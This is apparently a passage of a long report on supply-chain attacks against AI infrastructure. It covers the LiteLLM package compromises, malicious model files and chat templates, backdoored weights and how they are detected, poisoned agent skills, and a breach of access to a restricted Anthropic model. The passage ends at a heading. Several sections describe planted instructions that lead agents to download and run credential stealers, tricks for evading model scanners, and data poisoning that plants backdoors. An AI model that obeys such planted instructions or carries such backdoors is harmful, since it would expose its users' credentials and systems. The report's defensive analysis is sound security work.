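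LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version, and the malicious code copied the project's token for publishing on PyPI, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Snyk says the token was on a GitHub build machine, while Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* connects the attack to LiteLLM's pipeline on another build service, CircleCI. Snyk dates the theft to 24 March, but Robert says the Trivy team removed the malicious files on the evening of 19 March. The theft may have happened earlier than Snyk says, or LiteLLM's pipeline may have used a copy that survived the removal. In either case, the scanner only needed to read code, but it ran where it could also read the publishing token.

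### Why a gateway is a rich target

The insurer's gateway may hold cloud and database passwords as well as its API keys. A thief who gets into it can take all of these at once, whereas most other programs hold only the few secrets they need.

It isn't clear that the attackers chose LiteLLM for this reason. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) argues that they did, while Trend Micro describes LiteLLM as collateral damage in a campaign not specifically aimed at AI. The March malware fits Trend Micro's account better, because it collected any secrets it could find, including cryptocurrency wallets. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, suggests that the group picked tools that run close to valuable credentials, which would explain the two scanners as well as the gateway. Whoever attacked LiteLLM again in October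 was clearly interested in AI, because their malware queried the gateway's own database for the keys to model providers.

### A file that runs whenever Python starts

Version 1.82.7 hid its malicious code in the gateway's server file, so the code ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file called litellm_init.pth. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files among its installed packages. It runs any line that begins with "import" as code and treats the others as names of extra folders to search for packages. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the malware therefore ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

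Suppose one of the insurer's analysts had installed a tool for testing prompts, which had in turn installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The analyst may never have heard of LiteLLM. The next time she ran any Python script in the same environment, perhaps one that tidies a spreadsheet, the malware would have searched her computer for keys.

Checking an infected machine can also restart the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told users to check their version with pip, Python's package installer. But pip is a Python program, so on a machine with version 1.82.8 the check would have started the malware again. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* warns of the same problem with the October release, which also used startup files. It is safer to look for the files with the operating system's own tools, without starting Python.

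The startup file also exposed the March attack. It launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing, but that copy read the same file as it started and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after the package crashed inside his code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. The early discovery owed a lot to luck, though Trend Micro's claim that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code is probably too strong, since security firms examine new packages.

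Someone using the project owner's account closed the public GitHub report warning of the attack as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) concluded from this that attackers very likely controlled the owner's accounts.

### How long the releases were live

Published figures for how long users could download the March versions run from 40 minutes to five and a half hours, mostly because they use different end points. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 soon after. According to HackerNoon, PyPI quarantined the project at about 11:25, after which nobody could install any version of it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say the team and PyPI had deleted the two versions by 16:00. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain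 Attack* gives about five and a half hours because it counts up to the deletion. A figure of three hours also circulated, but it matches neither the quarantine nor the deletion.

Malicious copies of LiteLLM were available directly from PyPI for about 45 minutes, until the quarantine. LiteLLM still told everyone who had installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version to check their machines. That was sensible, because a company's own store of downloaded packages could have kept supplying a malicious copy after PyPI stopped.

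SOCRadar reasons that 40 minutes of exposure, for a package with about 3.4 million downloads a day, means hundreds of thousands of automated installations. The average rate gives a lower figure:

3,400,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 94,000 downloads.

Even that overestimates the number of infections, because some of those downloads would have been older versions, and a pipeline may download the same package again for every build.

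In August, two security companies tried to count the victims. Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that count and CloudSEK's estimate of close to 2,500 exposed organisations. Other accounts give CloudSEK's estimate as over 2,100.

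An organisation counts as "exposed" if data connected with it turned up in the stolen material, whether or not anyone used that data to break into its systems. A company could presumably appear in the archive because a supplier's files contained its server address or a password to one of its services. Some of the credentials may have stopped working before anyone tried them. The estimates could also be too low if the attackers took data that is not in the archive.

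### Trusted publishing and SLSA

In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process completely. They had a long-lived PyPI token, and PyPI accepted uploads from anyone who presented it. Trusted publishing is a newer method that does away with the stored token:

1. The project tells the package index in advance which repository and which workflow may publish its releases.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity.
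3. The index checks the statement and issues an upload token that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow uses this short-lived token to upload the package.

A stolen trusted publishing token no longer works the next day. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing in March, and had run Trivy in a separate job without permission to publish, the malicious scanner would have found no publishing token to steal. But code that runs inside the approved workflow can request its own token and use it immediately.

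The build service can also sign a provenance record for the package. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry framework that grades how hard these records are to forge. It has three levels for the build:

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tamper with the record from inside a build, with some effort |
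| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Run malicious code in a genuine build |

### True records for malicious TanStack packages

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries that programmers use to build websites. In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. The malicious versions came through the project's own pipeline and carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance.

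A provenance record of this kind gives the package's hash, the build service that made it, and the repository, code version and workflow the service used. The TanStack packages' records were accurate on all these points. The attackers did not need to forge them, because their code ran in the genuine build and the service then signed a record of that build. Such a record does not show whether the maintainers wanted the result or whether every program that ran during the build was harmless. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same problem for a model that someone poisons during training.

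An attacker can get code into a genuine build without a maintainer's password. One way is to compromise a tool that the pipeline runs, as happened with Trivy. Another is to tamper with the cache, where a pipeline keeps downloaded parts to speed up later builds. If the job that tests strangers' proposed changes can write to the cache that the release job uses, a stranger can leave an altered part there for the release job to pick up. SLSA's rules for Level 3 forbid this, but a customer can't tell from a provenance record how the project has set up its cache.

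The TanStack packages were part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which the security company Aikido discovered on 11 May. According to LiteLLM, the campaign involved malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. The affected packages included some from the French model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' answers. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and doesn't install Mistral's package.

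The attack affected two employees' devices at OpenAI, and the company replaced its signing certificates. Anyone with the private key behind such a certificate could make malware look like an OpenAI product, so replacing it makes sense even if nobody has found any misuse. Users may need newly signed copies of an application once the old certificate stops working.

### LiteLLM's pipeline signs malware

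LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the additions: a private repository for releases, trusted publishing, signed container images, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. But on 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published malware as version 1.107.0.

The cause was again a stolen credential that should have stopped working. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two LiteLLM employees, traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

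On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub doesn't require a second login step for this kind of token, so the token alone gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran workflows that copied more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

The attacker wanted the release workflow to fetch its code from a different repository. LiteLLM's rules required approval for that change, and the attacker couldn't get it, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

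The office laptop was not involved, because LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week so that engineers could release fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. That seems right, so a second person's approval offers little protection if one account can remove that requirement. Jensen and Wang's account replaces LiteLLM's first theory, that the tokens leaked through its gateway's logs. Some early coverage, including Help Net Security's, repeats that theory.

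Unlike the TanStack packages, LiteLLM's container image carried a trace of the attack. Its build record listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. Customers could have rejected the image automatically, but only if they had set their verification software to require the exact repository name. Software that checked only LiteLLM's signature would have accepted the image, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it.

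Comparing the package with the public source code would also have worked. The Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security found three files in the package that were missing from the source code on GitHub, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*. Endor Labs had found a similar mismatch in March. Someone reviewing only the GitHub code would have found nothing wrong either time.

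TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms spotted the October release within six minutes, but removing it took much longer. It appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it at 13:23. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers who used the official container image had been safe in March, but this time anyone who fetched the image tagged "latest" during those hours got the malware.

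The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, users would have downloaded about 237,000 copies of all versions in those 104 minutes. Roughly four in five downloads were therefore probably of older versions, which suggests that many users had set their software to stay on a particular release.

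Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key. The pipeline gets a temporary signing key based on its identity at the time, much as trusted publishing gives it a temporary upload token. There is no longer a permanent key to steal, but this would not have helped in October, when the attacker made the pipeline itself sign the malware. LiteLLM's decision to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers deals more directly with what went wrong.

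### Microsoft's agent-framework package

On 17 November, attackers published a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. The package index quarantined it after 31 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes for LiteLLM in March and 104 in October. Three cases are too few to show a trend, and response times may depend on the time of day and on who notices.

A second malicious upload followed. Quarantining a release does not stop an attacker from publishing another, and here the attackers evidently still had a way to do so or had found a new one. The Trivy team had the same problem in March, when it missed some of the attacker's access. Indexes and security firms seem to have become quicker at finding malicious packages, but publishers still struggle to shut intruders out completely.

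### Which defences would have worked

The table covers a customer who would otherwise have installed the malicious version, except for the last row, which covers what the publishers could have done.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting three days | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Internal mirror | Only with a delay or a review | Only with a delay or a review | Only with a delay or a review |
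| Throwaway build machines | No, but they remove backdoors | No, but they remove backdoors | No, but they remove backdoors |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Stops the theft, not the installation | Probably the same | Stops the theft, not the installation |
| Full credential replacement by the publisher | Yes, at Trivy | Unclear | Yes |

**Pinning by hash** means that the customer's configuration lists the exact hash of every permitted package, including dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. On PyPI, fixing the version number gives much of the same protection because nobody can replace a file already published there. Git and container tags can be moved to different code, so a version label is not enough for them. A pipeline that referred to the Trivy add-on by the hash of its code would have been unaffected by the moved tags on 19 March.

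However, the insurer still has to choose a new version and record its hash whenever it updates a pinned package. If that version is malicious, its hash will match and the installer will accept it. Tools that update the list automatically can add a new version within minutes of its release. Pinned packages also go without security fixes until someone updates them.

Waiting even one day before adopting new versions would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks. GMO Flatt Security's service holds new PyPI releases back for three days, and the company says none of its users were harmed in October. Waiting does not protect against malware that stays hidden for months, as the SolarWinds backdoor did.

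Security firms can find malware without waiting for anyone else to install it. In October, they found the malicious release by examining it as soon as it appeared. The objection that nobody will find the malware if everybody waits has some force for March, when a crash on a user's machine revealed the attack. A more practical difficulty is that a three-day wait conflicts with a two-day deadline for patching a flaw that strangers can reach. The insurer needs an exception for urgent fixes, and an employee should compare the new package with its public source before using it.

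An **internal mirror** is a company's own copy of a package index, from which all its machines install. It gives the insurer one place to delay new releases, record what each team uses and block bad versions. But a mirror that automatically copies every new release also passes on any malware. It may keep supplying a bad version after the public index has removed it, so someone has to delete that version from the mirror as well.

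Many build services create a fresh machine for each job and destroy it afterwards. This would have removed the persistent backdoor that ITPro describes in the March malware, and it stops one infected build from affecting the next. It doesn't protect the secrets a job holds while it runs, which the malware can copy in seconds, so giving each job as few secrets as possible is better protection.

The March and October malware both sent stolen data to addresses chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. Someone skimming a log could easily have missed them, but a firewall that allows outbound traffic only to listed destinations would have blocked both. Such a firewall suits a gateway well, because a gateway needs to reach only its model providers and a few internal systems. A build machine is harder to restrict because it usually has to reach GitHub. The October malware checked a file on GitHub every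 hour for the address of a server with further instructions. The firewall would have let it read the file but stopped it from contacting a server that was not on the list. An attacker might still have got the stolen data out by sending it to GitHub.

**Full credential replacement** is the only measure in the table that might have prevented the two LiteLLM attacks from starting. Trivy replaced some credentials while others still worked, and LiteLLM left one leaked key active for months. Customers who installed a malicious release also need to replace all their credentials, because the attacker still has them after the customer updates to a clean version. In October, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, to see which AI models they could reach.

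If the insurer had run the October release, it should first have disconnected the machine. Then, from a clean machine, it should have revoked every secret that the infected one could read, including the API key for each model provider, the database password, the cloud credentials and any keys for other servers. It should have issued replacements and rebuilt the gateway only after revoking the old secrets. It should also have looked for accounts and keys that it hadn't created, because an intruder could have used them to return after the old ones stopped working.

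## Downloaded models and agent skills that cannot be fully checked

An operator can compare a suspicious package with its public source code, as GMO Flatt Security did with LiteLLM, but a model's weights have no readable source to compare them with. Suppose the insurer's claims team finds a model on Hugging Face fine-tuned on insurance documents. It summarises claims better than the company's current model, but nobody at the company knows the account that published it. The team wants to know whether it may deploy the model.

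### A gate that asks for evidence

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an admission gate for this decision. Every outside model, dataset or package would have to pass the gate before entering a system the company trusts. They designed it against four threats: compromised packages, model files that run code when loaded, forged or missing provenance, and backdoored weights.

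The gate expects the publisher to make specific claims about the model and support them:

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data and code produced the model | Signed list of dataset hashes, training scripts and settings | Whether somebody had poisoned the data |
| Where the training ran | Signed list of package versions, chip type and drivers | Whether the machine's owner reported them honestly |
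| Which model this is | Name, version and hash, sometimes with a signer's identity | Whether the signer deserves trust |
| Loading it is safe | File format, and a declaration of any custom code | What the weights will do |
| Somebody has examined it | Scan reports and test results | Anything the tools can't detect |
| What it needs to run | List of network, file and GPU permissions | Harm it can do within those permissions |

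The publisher signs the training claims together with the model's hash, so nobody can reuse them for a different model. The other claims go into an AI-BOM.

The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures, and scans the packages and code. If the company has a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files), the gate can also use the results from it. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model with no signer, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and prompts the team for a safer format or a signature. If the model starts unexpected programs or contacts an unknown address while running in the sandbox, the gate blocks it.

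The insurer's candidate would probably go into quarantine too, unless its publisher has supplied signed claims. That is a sensible default, but nobody yet knows how well the gate works, because the four-page paper contains only a plan for an evaluation and no results. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on clean models will matter just as much.

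### Code in and around the model file

The gate's format rule addresses ordinary malware in a model file, which is the better-understood danger. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face. Both used pickle, the format that let attackers run code on inference servers. Loading either model would have opened a connection to the attacker's machine and given the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

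Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, which had not flagged either file. ReversingLabs found two weaknesses that could explain this. One was that Picklescan probably could not open the files, because the publisher had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them either, so the models look more like a trial of the technique than a serious campaign.

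The second, more fundamental weakness was that Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. The attacker put the malicious instructions at the start of the file and broken data after them. Python would run the malware and then stop with an error, while the scanner would stop at the error without reporting the malware. ReversingLabs confirmed this by adding a single byte near the end of a test file.

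Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and updated Picklescan to handle broken files. But the scanner also relied on a list of forbidden functions, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already found dangerous functions that were not on it.

A weights-only format avoids this problem because it has no way to name a function for the loading program to call, so scanners don't need a list of forbidden functions. A file in safetensors, the most common such format, starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers.

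GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, also stores weights without pickle, but it is less strict about what else the file contains. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. The title overstates this result by counting each download as a victim. He was also promoting his own scanner. Five is a minimum because he looked only for particular tricks.

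One publisher had added a Windows remote-control program to two GGUF model files, after the last block of weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything there. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it requires the listed blocks to fill the file exactly.

The hidden program did nothing until someone extracted it. The publisher later changed the models' chat template, the text and logic that format each conversation before the model reads it. The new template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it. In other models that Düzgün found, the template inserted a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script when the user's message contained a particular phrase.

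Models in safetensors format have chat templates too, usually in a separate file. They often come with other files that can do harm:

- A configuration file can name custom Python code for the loading program to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models, found by the security company JFrog, that stole credentials this way before the program read any weights. One contained no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The code runs only if the user has allowed custom code.
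- A repository can include a script and ask the user to run it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page with such a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and other data. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number.

The insurer can deal with most of this by accepting only safetensors files, refusing custom code, ignoring download counts, and comparing the chat template with the one from the original model's developer. A changed template is much easier to spot than changed weights because a person can read the template.

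### Harmful behaviour learned into the weights

A safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model. An attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want, and the model learns this pairing like everything else in its training. The insurer's candidate model might summarise claims well but recommend payment whenever a claim contains one odd phrase. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* (Sood and Zeadally, 2025) gives the example of an AI login system that admits anyone who enters a particular pattern.

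An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data. In the largest published test of this kind, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

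In the experiment, the number of documents needed to poison a model barely changed as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so training on more data gave the larger models little protection. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would have meant about 43 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

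The main backdoor in these experiments was a simple one in which a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. More complicated behaviour, such as approving certain claims, might take more documents, and the result might not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

This matters most for models from honest developers, who collect text from the public web and can't read it all. Someone who gets a few hundred pages into that collection may be able to plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. If whoever ran the account that fine-tuned the insurer's candidate model was dishonest, planting one would have been much easier, because they chose every fine-tuning document themselves.

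### How well detection works

The strongest detection result comes from Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner. It makes a model generate text without a prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and will repeat parts of them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

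If one in 100 models on the insurer's shortlist had a backdoor of this kind, then at that detection rate about one in 800 of the models that passed would still have one. That is a useful improvement, but the figure applies only to backdoors like those in the test, where a fixed trigger produces a fixed output. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models.

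An attacker can build a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt rather than to a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, as Microsoft's scanner does, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not test the rest of the scanner, which depends on this step.

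An auditor who has a model's weights can examine how fine-tuning changed them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares these changes with those in models known to be clean. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model.

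That correction is encouraging, but the insurer doesn't know what learning rate the unknown account used, or what other settings might look suspicious. The insurer would also need clean fine-tuned models for comparison. The researchers tested small models, and their threshold for one family, Qwen, is based on a single clean model.

Backdoors are much harder to detect if the insurer can only send questions to a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed a model's answers back to it as new questions. This set off a backdoor in 23 of 1,067 attempts (2.16%), compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same question. On Llama-3.2, the loop found one trigger in 190 attempts on the backdoored model and raised two false alarms in 193 attempts on the clean one, so an auditor would have learned very little from a single alarm.

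Another approach is to detect a backdoor when it activates. Many operators speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors how often the large model accepts these guesses. When a backdoor activates, the large model starts writing text that the draft model didn't predict, so it accepts fewer guesses. In the main experiments, the monitor missed at most 0.3% of questions containing a trigger. Most false alarms came from short answers.

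SpecGuard adds almost no overhead for an operator that already uses speculative decoding, and the operator doesn't need to know the trigger. However, it relies on the draft model being clean. If the insurer downloaded both models from the same account, the draft model might contain the same backdoor, in which case it would correctly predict the harmful answer.

None of these methods can certify that a model has no backdoors. They were all tested on backdoors that researchers had planted, and an attacker who has read the papers can design a backdoor to evade these methods.

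### Signatures and bills of materials

Model signing applies the signatures described earlier to a whole model. A model usually has many files, so the signing tool hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature covers the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. Many tools use Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an account or a build pipeline, so the publisher doesn't have to keep a permanent key.

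As with a single weights file, a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor. If somebody slips 250 poisoned documents into an honest developer's training data, the customer's signature check still succeeds, because it doesn't test how the model answers questions.

A signer can also change a model and sign it again. If the publisher of the GGUF malware had signed its models, it could have signed the new chat template too. Customers who checked only the signer's name would have missed the change, which they could have noticed by comparing the new hashes with a record of the originals.

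An AI-BOM is more useful after something has gone wrong. An operator who learns that a dataset was poisoned can use AI-BOMs to identify which models to withdraw, provided that the models' publishers listed the dataset.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many public models have signatures or AI-BOMs. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but the G7's minimum contents for AI-BOMs are voluntary and date only from 2026. Tan and colleagues designed their gate assuming that signed provenance will often be missing or unreliable. An insurer that refused every unsigned model would probably have few to choose from.

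### Proving how somebody made a model

Most claims about how a model was trained rest on the publisher's word. Property attestation tries to replace this with evidence from the hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs training, fine-tuning or testing inside a protected virtual machine with a protected Nvidia H100. The system hashes the inputs and outputs, and the processor signs the hashes along with the name of the operation.

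For the insurer's candidate, such a report could show which base model, dataset and fine-tuning settings produced these exact weights. Other reports could show that a model achieved its published test score, or that it gave a particular answer to a question. The publisher doesn't have to reveal the weights or the data. An auditor could examine the dataset privately and publish its hash, and the insurer could check that it matches the hash in the report.

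Large datasets don't fit in protected memory. The program instead reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and somebody could change a record between readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime number. If three records had hashes of 2, 5 and 7, the product would be 70 in any order. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so nobody can secretly swap two records.

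The researchers measured how much time this added on a machine that already had Intel's protection switched on:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
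| A chat of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The first, second and fourth rows are for datasets that stay on the disk. Answering the single question is slow because the system must first hash the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 27 seconds. In a longer chat it does this only once. Fine-tuning has the lowest overhead in the table and is also the step the insurer most wants to check.

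The proof depends on Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPU working correctly, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks. That is a serious limitation here because the publisher may own the machine, and TEE.fail showed that an owner can forge Intel's reports.

The largest model they trained from scratch was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and they leave training across many machines for later work. Even a perfect report would identify the dataset but not show whether it contained poisoned documents.

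### What the insurer should do with the candidate

The insurer should not deploy this model if it can get similar results from a safer source. It could take a base model from a well-known developer and fine-tune it on its own claims. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples took Chantasantitam and colleagues less than four and a half hours on one H100, so this isn't a large project. The insurer would still have to trust the base model's developer, but not an unknown account as well.

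If the claims team insists on using the downloaded model, the insurer can limit the damage a backdoor could do. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model few permissions, restricting its network access and logging what it does. These limits work well against theft, but they wouldn't stop a model from recommending that the company pay a false claim. An employee who reads the original claim before approving a large payment would be more likely to catch that.

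### Agent skills that change after installation

The same decision is harder for agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. The insurer might install one that explains how to fill in a regulator's form. A skill's text is easy to read, unlike a model's weights, but its effect depends on how the agent interprets it.

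In July 2026 somebody copied a set of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name on skills.sh, a public registry. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the skills were harmless copies when they appeared on 5 July, but that on 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup document in seven places. The document contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys for cloud services and code repositories. By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the set.

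That number is the registry's total of installs across several skills that refer to one another. One person could account for many of those installs, so the total is not a count of victims. Anyone who reviewed the skills before 11 July would have found nothing wrong with their text, and the skills' install counts made them look trustworthy.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

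The main skill files described ordinary work. The harmful step was in the separate setup document, which an agent would open only if Paperclip was missing. That document presented the download as part of the official installation, and legitimate documentation often contains similar instructions. The malicious program was on the attacker's server, so a scanner that examined every file in the skill would not have detected it, and the attacker could replace it at any time.

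A scanner for ordinary code can look for dangerous functions. With a skill, the danger comes from what the agent can already do, which may include reading files, using passwords and running commands. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that a malicious skill can use all of these abilities without exploiting any software flaw. Whether a sentence in a skill causes harm depends on which model reads it, what the user has asked for and what the agent has permission to do. A scanner that uses a language model to assess the text has to rely on assumptions about all three, and the skill's author can also try to mislead it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

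Running a skill and watching what the agent does seems to work better than scanning it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology could disguise malicious skills to get past most scanners. Their tool runs each skill in a sandbox and tracks whether sensitive data leaves the sandbox. It caught 97% of artificial attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones.

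Those error rates would still leave a lot of malware in a registry. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills for the OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. At the time, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. If the sandbox tool had the same error rates on that collection, it would miss about 44 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. It might also miss a skill that is harmful only in a situation the test didn't create.

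The insurer should therefore copy each skill it approves, including every document the skill refers to, and have its agents load only that copy. This would have kept the clean version from 5 July in place after the attacker changed the original. The copy doesn't help if it contains instructions to fetch something from the internet, so an employee should look for such instructions and remove them. An agent that only fills in forms also doesn't need a command line or cloud passwords, and without them it could not have run the program in the Paperclip skills.

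## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

The rule of granting only the access a task needs applies to people as well as agents. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. By their account, they stole no weights and broke no encryption. The incident matters because Anthropic relied mainly on restricted access to prevent misuse.

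### Why Anthropic limited access

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld it because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company claimed the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. These claims come from Anthropic, but Mozilla also said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

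On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 named partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations. They were to use it to fix important software before attackers had anything comparable.

AI companies usually also run classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model, the classifiers monitored these partners' requests but didn't block them. That was reasonable, since a defender may need a working attack to test a fix. But it left little to stop an outsider who got in with a partner's permissions. Nobody has said whether the contractor's access had the same settings.

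### What happened in April

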